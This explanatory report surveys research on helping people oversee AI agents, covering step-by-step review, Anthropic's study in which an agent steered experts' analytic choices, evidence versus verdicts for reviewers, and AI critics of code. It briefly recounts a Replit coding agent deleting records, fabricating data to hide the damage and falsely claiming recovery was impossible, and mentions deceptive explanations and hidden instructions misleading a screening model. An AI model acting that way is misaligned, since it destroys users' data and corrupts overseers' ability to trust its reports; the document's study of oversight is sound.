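Sabouri and colleagues tried involving the user throughout with PISTA, an agent that works in Microsoft Excel. Before it starts, PISTA lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that later steps depend on, and groups the minor operations in between. At each pause, the user sees what the agent did and why, the formula, and the cells that the formula reads and fills. The user can ask a question or correct that step alone. If later steps depend on the correction, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

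Much of this design came from a first study with eight people, who used a simpler version that paused at every step. They liked the pauses, but five hesitated to correct anything because they couldn't predict how a correction would affect later steps. All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what to check. One complained that the agent didn't explain why it had chosen one option over the others.

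In the main study, 16 people, mostly graduate students, did one task with PISTA and one with a stripped-down version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Each task had five requirements.

| Average per session | PISTA | Stripped-down version |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems noticed | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
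| Length of each instruction | 12.9 words | 27.6 words |

Participants clearly understood more after using PISTA. They gave fuller accounts of what the agent had done, and the difference was statistically significant. They also felt more in control, and 12 of the 16 reported a stronger sense of ownership. But the finished spreadsheets were hardly any better. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the number of problems noticed, and with 16 people the gap of 0.37 could easily be chance. Their claim that participants caught errors a later review would have missed rests largely on the participants' own reports.

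The effect on trust is more worrying. Participants trusted PISTA more, and one felt less need to check thoroughly as a result. Watching every step may make people feel that they have checked it. Sabouri and colleagues see taking part as a way to build well-founded trust, but here trust rose while about half the requirements still went unmet.

The study also can't show whether taking part is better than approving a plan, because the comparison group reviewed finished work and had no plan to approve. PISTA pauses after making a change, which is fine in a spreadsheet that keeps the old version. For the accountant's access, the agent would have to pause before running the command.

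Pauses also slow the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in sessions with Anthropic's Claude come from agents waiting for people. An agent that stopped at every step would add to these delays.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that people need to oversee agents before, during and after the work. In the billing case, the approved plan could connect oversight before the work with oversight during it. The plan included "read-only" access, so an assistant could compare each later action with it and alert the manager only when the agent departed from it. The manager would then be interrupted once, when the agent chose `finance-admin`.

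### When the agent describes its own action

The agent is a natural choice to write the briefing because it already has the context, but it may have misunderstood that context. In the billing case, the agent misunderstood the role, so it would probably have written something like "Gives the accountant finance access, as requested." That briefing would have been honest, because the agent hadn't noticed its mistake, but it would have repeated the mistake instead of exposing it.

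An agent can also be wrong about what is reversible. Huang describes an investor who was using a coding agent from Replit in 2025. The agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and made up 4,000 user records to hide the damage. When the investor asked whether the data could be recovered, the agent wrongly said it couldn't.

An accurate briefing can still push the reviewer towards one answer. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, gave 167 people AI advice with explanations that matched each person's own criteria to varying degrees. In two of the three tasks, people agreed with the advice more often when the match was closer. An agent that has learned what a particular manager cares about could win approval more easily without its actions getting any better.

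### How an agent's preferences became the experts' choices

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that when experts work with AI agents, the agent writes the code and the expert makes the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the research paper behind that article, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had.

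Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative ran an advisory service for farms, and its board wanted to know whether to expand or discontinue it. The board was looking for a rise in productivity of about 3% to 4%. On the way to a recommendation, participants had to make four decisions on which competent analysts could disagree. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the options:

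| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare levels, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms to assess | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weight of each farm | Equal | By production |

Without participants knowing, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned option, not to alter the data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

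On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate would be 86% if the agent determined 72% of the decisions and the other 28% split evenly. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated the same effect, 72 percentage points.

In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Participants who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

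Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected the coin toss.

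The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted participants' choices by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The indirect effect may have been larger. In an exploratory analysis by Herdagdelen and colleagues, a prediction based only on the agent's assigned preferences in the four earlier decisions was right for 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This makes sense if the choice of measure or method could move the estimate across the board's threshold. A manager who reviewed only the recommendation would have missed most of the decisions that led to it.

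These results don't fit the usual idea of over-reliance, which requires the assistant to be wrong. Here both options were defensible, so a reviewer looking for errors would have found none. The study also doesn't show whether the agent persuaded people or they simply went along with it. Going along may have been a sensible use of effort, since the task was fictional and lasted an hour.

The study has other limits, most of which Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge. The agent had instructions to take a side, which agents normally don't have. The study used only one task, with artificial data. The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly only after the first 17 participants had begun. None of this seems likely to account for a 72-point effect, though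 people working in their own field on a decision they would have to live with might well push back more.

The analysts would not necessarily have done better alone. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports serious flaws in 6% of analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it. The AI-assisted work was also faster, with a median of 65 minutes compared with 90. But according to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the group without AI had only 11 people, all of whom had chosen to work that way. The 55% therefore represents six analyses, and the two groups may have differed to begin with. Still, an agent could make an expert's work more competent while also making the expert's choices.

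### Who should supply what

One remedy is to have a separate model write the briefing. In the billing case this would probably work well, provided the model looked up the role's permissions itself. If it relied on the agent's summary, it would repeat the agent's mistake.

A separate model would help less with the farming decisions. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A second copy of the model would presumably favour those options too, and the reviewer might mistake that agreement for independent confirmation. A model from another developer might differ more, although Shi and colleagues found that the errors of two developers' models overlapped more with each other than with people's.

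The model that writes the briefing also determines what the briefing emphasises. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered more accurately on average after reading an AI's analysis, but every model except one also led some people to abandon correct answers. Some did so after the analysis drew their attention to a single striking cue.

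Facts taken directly from the system avoid much of this problem. The cloud service can list what `finance-admin` permits, the action log contains the refusal at 9:14, and a backup system can show whether a copy of the data exists. The agent's misunderstanding doesn't change any of these. Checking Replit's own systems would have shown the investor that the data was recoverable.

But facts help only if the reviewer looks at them, and only six of PISTA's 16 users used the feature that showed the formulas. The system also has no record of the agent's assumptions unless someone asks the agent for them. And facts wouldn't have protected the farming analysts, because their agent was told to stay honest and didn't need to get any facts wrong.

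When a competent analyst could prefer either option, the more promising remedy is to show the options without a recommendation. The agent influenced people by arguing for one option and rarely explaining why a competent analyst might prefer the other. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents make the best case for each option or ask for the person's view first. Turner thinks users can partly achieve this now by giving the agent a standing instruction to point out such choices and explain why an analyst might choose differently.

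The study didn't test these ideas, and its evidence on asking first is mixed. Participants who had taken a side kept it 40% of the time when the agent disagreed, whereas participants overall went against the agent in 14% of decisions. But the people who took a side early may already have had stronger opinions. A neutral list also gives the reviewer more work, and whoever writes it can still omit a good option.

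In the billing case, the manager asked for one of two access levels, read-only or full control. A briefing that presented both as reasonable options, each with its advantages, would obscure this. When the request settles the matter, the briefing should plainly state any mismatch between the request and the agent's action. It should withhold a recommendation only when the request leaves the matter open.

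A developer could combine these remedies by choosing a source for each line of the briefing. In the manager's briefing, the request and the refusal would come from the action log, and the role's permissions would come from the cloud service. A separate model would compare them and write the line about the mismatch. The agent would still have to state its own assumption, and the briefing should label that line as the agent's account.

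## Choosing between evidence, explanation and a verdict

An assistant that finds something wrong with an action can tell the reviewer in several ways. In the billing case, it could show the manager evidence, such as the original request beside the cloud service's list of what `finance-admin` permits. It could write an explanation, a short argument that the role goes far beyond the request. Or it could give only a verdict, "deny", perhaps with a figure for its confidence. A busy reviewer might well prefer the verdict, because it can be read in a second and the evidence takes some thought. Most experiments on these forms of help used tasks other than reviewing agents' actions, such as checking facts or screening proposals. In those experiments, the form of the help strongly affected what people did when the AI was wrong.

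### Sending doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. The sentences came from answers Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had already labelled each sentence, and their majority label counted as correct.

The researchers also trained a version of Google's Gemini model to check the sentences:

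1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for each claim.
3. It picked out useful passages and quoted them word for word.
4. It reasoned about whether the quotes supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

The model did this 50 times per sentence. Software threw out attempts in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of attempts that reached it became the AI's confidence. If the model judged a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 attempts, the answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

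The AI got 87.7% of the sentences right. Individual raters, who worked online and could search the web, got 75.1% right, and their majority votes were right for 80.6%. Although the AI was more accurate overall, it did much worse on sentences where its confidence was low, and people's accuracy fell less on those sentences. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's answer when its confidence was above 0.62 and used people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences.

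| Who judged the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on those 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People without help | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People with search results and quotes | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Using people's votes added about 30 correct answers, and giving people evidence added about 37 more. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. Still, a range of thresholds below 0.74 gave better results than the AI alone.

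*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives a general rule for dividing cases this way. Suppose the AI gives a probability x that a statement is true. If its probabilities are accurate, following the AI gives the right answer with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the share of such statements that people get right when they see x. A person should then decide only where V(x) is greater than max(x, 1 − x). To illustrate with invented figures, if the AI is 95% sure and people who see that figure are right 90% of the time, asking them lowers accuracy by five percentage points. If the AI is 60% sure and people are right 70% of the time, asking them raises accuracy by ten points.

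The three economists measured V(x) in one fact-checking experiment and used it to predict how well five arrangements would do in another. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing the AI's probability. Hiding that probability from them made almost no difference, since an uncertain prediction gave them little information. When people had to decide every case, though, it clearly helped to show them the AI's probability. A signal with three levels worked about as well as the exact figure.

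### What to show the person who decides

In the DeepMind study, people who checked the doubtful sentences had help from an AI that was worse at them than they were. To find out which parts of its output were still useful, Jain and colleagues split raters into ten separate groups, with about 72 people in each. One group worked alone and the others saw different parts of the output. These are the individual raters' results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences:

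| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Showing raters both the AI's reasoning and its verdict helped them most when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they did worse than chance. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and the overall gain over working alone was not statistically significant.

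Raters who saw only search results and quotes gained eight points in accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy did not fall, and the rise from 61.5% to 64.0% could be chance. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. The way the AI reached its answers also helps explain the difference. At a confidence of 0.6, four in ten of its attempts had reached the opposite verdict, yet the rater saw one attempt from the majority, with its reasoning. The quotes at least let the rater reach the other conclusion.

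Selecting the evidence seems to have helped. Raters who got the search results without the selected quotes did no better than those working alone, and they took the longest. A simple debate, which put one AI argument for each verdict side by side, didn't raise accuracy either. It had twice as much text as any other form of assistance, and the raters may have ignored much of it.

When the AI was wrong, a bare verdict did not cause a statistically significant drop in raters' accuracy, but a verdict with a confidence figure did. This is a problem for designers who want to use confidence figures to warn people about doubtful answers. Raters also over-relied on the AI despite an on-screen warning that its output could be misleading. When the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy, raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on the sentences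 the AI got wrong.

Practice may account for about half of the apparent two-point gain from evidence in the first table. The 91.3% came from a follow-up open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of its raters had more experience than the unaided raters behind the 89.3%. In a third wave, individuals working alone got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first. Sending the doubtful sentences to these practised raters, without any help, brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. The comparison between groups that worked at the same time is a fairer test of evidence, and there evidence raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%.

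Evidence no longer made a significant difference for the practised raters. Those who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0% on the doubtful sentences, compared with 74.1% for those who saw nothing. An organisation that tests its briefings on new reviewers could therefore choose a form that makes the same reviewers less accurate a few months later.

### Why a good explanation can do harm

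A field experiment with real decisions found something similar. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, screened entries to its 2024 health equity challenge. Its 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, made 3,002 decisions on 48 entries. They judged some entries without AI help, some with a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with the recommendation and written reasons for it.

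*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. On objective criteria, written reasons from the AI made no difference to how often evaluators followed it. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed it 12 points more often when it gave reasons, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else. This is probably because people can check a fact for themselves but have no obvious way to check a fluent argument about an entry's promise.

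Greater deference did not lead to better decisions. In a second paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) found that both kinds of AI help improved on unaided screening, but that adding reasons to the recommendation brought no further improvement. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a later version of the paper credits only the bare recommendations with improving decisions. The reasons led evaluators to reject more entries that an expert panel would have passed, because evaluators overruled the AI less often when it was wrong. The panel's opinion is only a substitute for the truth, since nobody knows which projects would have succeeded.

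Making the explanations more or less persuasive doesn't seem to help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a large experiment in which people were about as accurate when they saw only an AI's prediction as when they also saw an explanation, however persuasive it was. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

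Persuasiveness is also a poor guide to honesty. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested 589 people and found that deceptive AI explanations persuaded them more than honest ones did. This is another reason to be careful with explanations from the agent under review.

People may accept explanations because checking them is too much work. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's answer. If this is right, an explanation should make the check easier than the original task. In the billing case, the manager would have to investigate the role to check "this role is too broad", but could confirm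 "this role can delete the customer database" in a few seconds if the explanation linked to that permission.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

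People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Explanations and confidence figures made no significant difference. The result depended more on which of the two was better alone. When the person was better, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

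Two of the tasks show the pattern clearly, because the researchers used the same interface and the AI was equally accurate on both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain why DeepMind got better results by sending people only the doubtful sentences. People were less accurate than the AI over the whole set, like the hotel-review judges, but more accurate on the doubtful sentences, like the bird-watchers.

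An update in October 2026 found much the same as the original review, although the review's more recent experiments had suggested that results might differ with newer AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on obstacles to overseeing AI, points out that the review found no overall gain or loss when restricted to experiments from 2022 and 2023. For the update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new and all about generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work, so some of the data may be wrong.

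Unlike the first review, the update found that people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. Deference alone could produce this result, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence from DeepMind and MIT Solve. If the accuracy rates in the DeepMind table applied to an easier set of sentences, on which the AI was right 95% of the time, raters who saw reasoning and verdicts would get about 84% right, compared with 79% for those who saw only evidence. The more persuasive form gives better average results whenever the AI is right more than about 74% of the time, though at 95% the raters would do better still by copying the AI. It would also leave them much worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is usually why an organisation wants a reviewer.

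Feedback may make explanations more useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the first review and found that only ten had let participants learn the right answers as they went. When people got explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it came from only 24 results and could be due to chance. No experiment compared participants who got feedback with participants who didn't, so other differences between the studies may explain this. The participants in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, who did better than their chat assistant, had such feedback, but reviewers of live agents often don't.

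### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to limit over-reliance is to make reviewers decide first. The reviewer reads the request and the proposed action, records "allow" or "deny", and only then sees the assistant's view. The reviewer can still change the decision, but has first formed an opinion without the AI's influence. Independent opinions are valuable because people and AI tend to make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which, for this reason, combinations of people and AI did better than either alone.

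Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. It is less certain how much this would affect a reviewer's work, because the analysts in Anthropic's farming study often gave up their first opinion when the agent disagreed.

Agarwal and colleagues compared people who saw the AI's probability with a statistical formula that combined people's assessments and the AI's as well as possible. At least 7.7% of the people's errors came from weighing the information badly, mostly because they trusted their own information too much. But letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident worked about as well as the formula. Collecting separate judgements therefore seems most worthwhile where a person has to make every decision.

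The drawback is that the assistant can't save the reviewer any time on the first judgement. DeepMind's unaided raters began by checking about 25 sentences an hour, or 2.4 minutes each. At that rate, a reviewer would need about an hour and a half to make first judgements on 40 actions. At the eight seconds per action that Yan's participants took, the reviewer would need about five minutes, but might mostly be clicking "allow" out of habit. Such a quick judgement might also do harm if the reviewer then defended it.

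*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that methods like this were most helpful to people who already tended to reason things through, and warns that users typically abandon demanding systems in routine work. It makes sense to reserve the method for high-stakes actions, where a reviewer is more likely to accept the extra effort.

If an organisation records reviewers' first judgements and later learns which decisions were right, it can also count how often reviewers gave up a correct judgement because the assistant was wrong, and how often they kept a mistaken one when the assistant was right. From the final decisions alone, it couldn't tell these cases from ones in which the reviewer would have made the same mistake without help.

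### From sentences and proposals to actions

Neither the DeepMind raters nor the MIT Solve evaluators had to approve an agent's actions. The closest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues. Their raters caught fewer unsafe plans when they saw a model's answers and reasons, though something else may have caused the drop.

The case for selected evidence probably also applies to reviewing agents, because an agent's run leaves plenty of material that an assistant can quote word for word. In the billing case, the best line in the briefing was "You asked for read-only access to bills. This role gives full control of the account." That line implies a conclusion, but like the selected quotes in the DeepMind study, it presents facts, and the manager can check both of them. A verdict such as "High risk, 90% confident" would give the manager nothing to check.

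Evidence about actions is also harder to find. A rater can look up whether phosphorus feeds algae, but no web page lists what a command will do to one company's account. The assistant has to get that from the company's own systems, for example with a dry run, which lists the changes a command would make without making them. Records may not settle what the user wanted. Such questions are more like MIT Solve's subjective criteria, on which written reasons had the most influence.

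Dividing cases by confidence needs more changes before it suits agents. DeepMind's threshold treated both kinds of error as equally bad, and would let an agent delete a database if the screening model was 63% sure that the deletion was acceptable. For actions, the threshold has to depend on the possible damage, so a deletion might need a person's approval even when the model is 99% sure.

The confidence figure is also a problem. DeepMind got it by running the model 50 times on each sentence, which would be slow and expensive for every action of a busy agent. Agreement between runs also can't reveal a mistake that every run makes. If an attacker's hidden instructions misled the model the same way each time, its confidence would be high and the action would never reach a person.

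Even with a good confidence figure, the method helps only if people are better than the model at judging the cases they receive. Anthropic's testers caught few of the dangerous commands that the screening model missed, but they saw a bare prompt, and nobody had told them that the command was doubtful. They might have done better if they had seen a dry run and a quote from the request, or if they had known that a model had held the command. That knowledge could also act as a verdict, since a reviewer who sees only held actions may start to treat every hold as advice to deny.

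The time reviewers have could matter just as much. DeepMind's raters spent minutes on each sentence and were told to put quality before speed, while people answering permission prompts usually spend seconds. These experiments don't show whether carefully chosen evidence would still help more than a verdict at that pace.

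## Using a second AI to find faults

A critic is an AI that looks for faults in another AI's work and reports them to a person, usually as a list that gives the location of each fault and describes what is wrong. This gives the reviewer more to check than a bare verdict such as "deny". But the reviewer still has to work out which of the reported faults are real, and the critic may have missed others.

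Any capable model can act as a critic if someone prompts it to look for problems. Developers can also train a model for the job, but this is difficult because the people who grade its reports may not know what faults the work contains.

### How OpenAI trained a critic

OpenAI dealt with this by planting the faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that criticised code written by ChatGPT. They trained it like this:

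1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written and added a subtle bug.
2. They described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs harder to find.
4. They ranked several AI critiques of the altered code alongside their own description.
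5. A second model learned to predict such rankings, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

The contractors knew where the bug was, so they could tell whether a critique identified it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the software involved. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

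Other contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added any, and their main contribution was to remove bad ones. Their critiques covered the serious problems more fully than those of people working alone, and about as fully as CriticGPT's. Jain and colleagues count this as a failure to achieve complementarity, because the pair did not outperform the AI. But the pair's critiques had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than unaided people's.

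McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The critic clearly directed people to errors that the first rater had missed, although some raters may have deferred to it, and most of its reports did not lead to a much lower rating.

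### Why finding more faults means inventing more

Some of the comments a critic could make are much more likely to be right than others. A critic that makes only the likeliest ones will miss real faults. Making more comments will catch some of those faults but will also add mistakes.

CriticGPT had a setting for this. It wrote 28 candidate critiques, and software chose the one with the highest score:

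score = predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique has 3 comments and a predicted quality of 2.0, and another has 6 comments and a predicted quality of 1.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique scores higher, 2.3 to 2.0. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, 3.2 to 2.9. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which bonus would help raters most. A reviewer might want the long critique for a program that handles payments and the short one for a program that formats a newsletter.

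Invented faults can also do damage if someone acts on them. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared AI reviewers that gave only a verdict with reviewers that also explained the problem and proposed a fix. Asking for the explanation and fix raised the false alarm rate by 5.4 percentage points, and some of the proposed edits broke code that was already correct.

Invented faults are hard to count because programs labelled correct may have real bugs. The same paper repeated an earlier study by Jin and Chen, in which AI reviewers had rejected an average of 60.7% of programs labelled correct. The new reviewers rejected 20.3% under the original scoring. But the earlier study's software had never run the tests for one set of programs, so some programs with real bugs had been labelled correct. With corrected labels, the false alarm rate was 5.9% for reviewers that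 explained and fixed faults, and 3.7% for those that gave only a verdict.

### Checking four reported faults

Suppose a museum asks an agent for a program that emails a reminder to "members who have agreed to email and whose membership ends in the next 30 days". The agent writes it, and a critic reports four faults.

| Critic's report | What the reviewer finds | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
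| The program also emails members who haven't agreed to email. | A dry run lists 212 recipients marked "no email". | Sends the program back, then repeats the dry run on the new version. |
| Members whose membership ends today get no reminder. | This is true, but the request doesn't make clear whether today counts. | Asks the membership manager. |
| Some members will get two reminders, because the member list has a row for each email address. | The list has 1,840 rows and 1,840 different member numbers, so each member has one row. | Dismisses the report and tells the agent not to act on it. |
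| The name `list2` is unclear. | It is unclear, but harmless. | Lets the agent rename it, without delaying the program. |

The third fault is the invented one. It sounds plausible, and the obvious fix is to send only one email to each address. But then two members who share an address would get only one reminder between them. An agent that automatically corrected everything on the critic's list would introduce this bug.

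The reviewer could dismiss the report quickly because the critic had given a fact about the member list as its reason. A vaguer warning about "possible duplicate emails" would have taken longer to rule out.

Now suppose the reminder links to last year's renewal form, and the critic missed this. A reviewer who carefully dealt with all four reports and then approved the program would send hundreds of members to the wrong page. The reviewer could have caught the error by opening one of the emails and clicking the link.

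### AI review of code

Software teams now widely use AI critics because coding agents write code faster than people can read it. Typically, the critic comments on a pull request, and a developer decides what to do about the comments before merging the changes.

Developers reject many of these comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, that developers had replied to. Developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. Common reasons for rejection were that the comment was wrong, repeated something or fell outside the purpose of the change. But more than 90% of CodeRabbit's comments got no reply, and developers may have acted on some of those.

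Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, measured whether suggested code ended up in the project. Across 300 open-source projects, developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. In a sample of rejected AI suggestions that someone had answered, 28.7% were incorrect, but in 24.0% the developer had made a different fix, so the AI had probably found a real problem.

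Acceptance also does not measure what a critic misses. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test that uses known defects, Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the defects. The best systems found about a third.

Catch rates vary a lot with the test. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people had found during review or after the change was merged. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. These reviewers could search the whole project and run code. The two review set-ups tested in *CR-Bench-v2* could do neither, which may explain part of the difference in catch rates between the two tests. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on two very large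 private repositories at a single company, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the code.

Six leading models, acting as reviewers, opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

A harder test used wrong code that had already passed a project's standard tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes, 55 of them wrong, at three levels of effort. Across the nine combinations of model and effort, the models rejected wrong changes in 205 of 495 reviews (41%) and correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). More effort helped, but even the best combination accepted 45% of the wrong changes. The true catch rate may be higher, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the failed test checked.

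### Whether people review better with a critic

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their test. People had caught about half of these bugs during review, and Claude found 64.2% of the rest, so the total is 50% + (64.2% × 50%) = 82.1%. This assumes that people would still find everything they found alone, and would recognise every real bug on Claude's list.

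An experiment with 29 professional developers casts doubt on the first assumption. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that developers who started from an AI review tended to focus on the places it pointed to and search less elsewhere. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the AI review increased the number of minor problems developers found but not the number of serious ones, and it saved no time. Today's critics are much better at finding serious bugs, so a new experiment might well turn out differently.

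*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 89% checked whether AI comments were valid. But people who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. The survey measured opinions, and a developer can't easily notice a bug that both they and the AI missed.

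Often no person reads the critic's report. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents. It found that 61.38% had no recorded review, only agents reviewed 22.6%, and people took part in reviewing 15.9%. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), developers merged 45.20% of pull requests that only AI had reviewed and 68.37% of those that only people had reviewed. The paper attributes the lower rate to noisy AI comments, but people may also choose to review the changes they care about most.

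### Two AIs arguing before a judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Each can point out the other's mistakes, so a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone may recognise it when one of the AIs explains it. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

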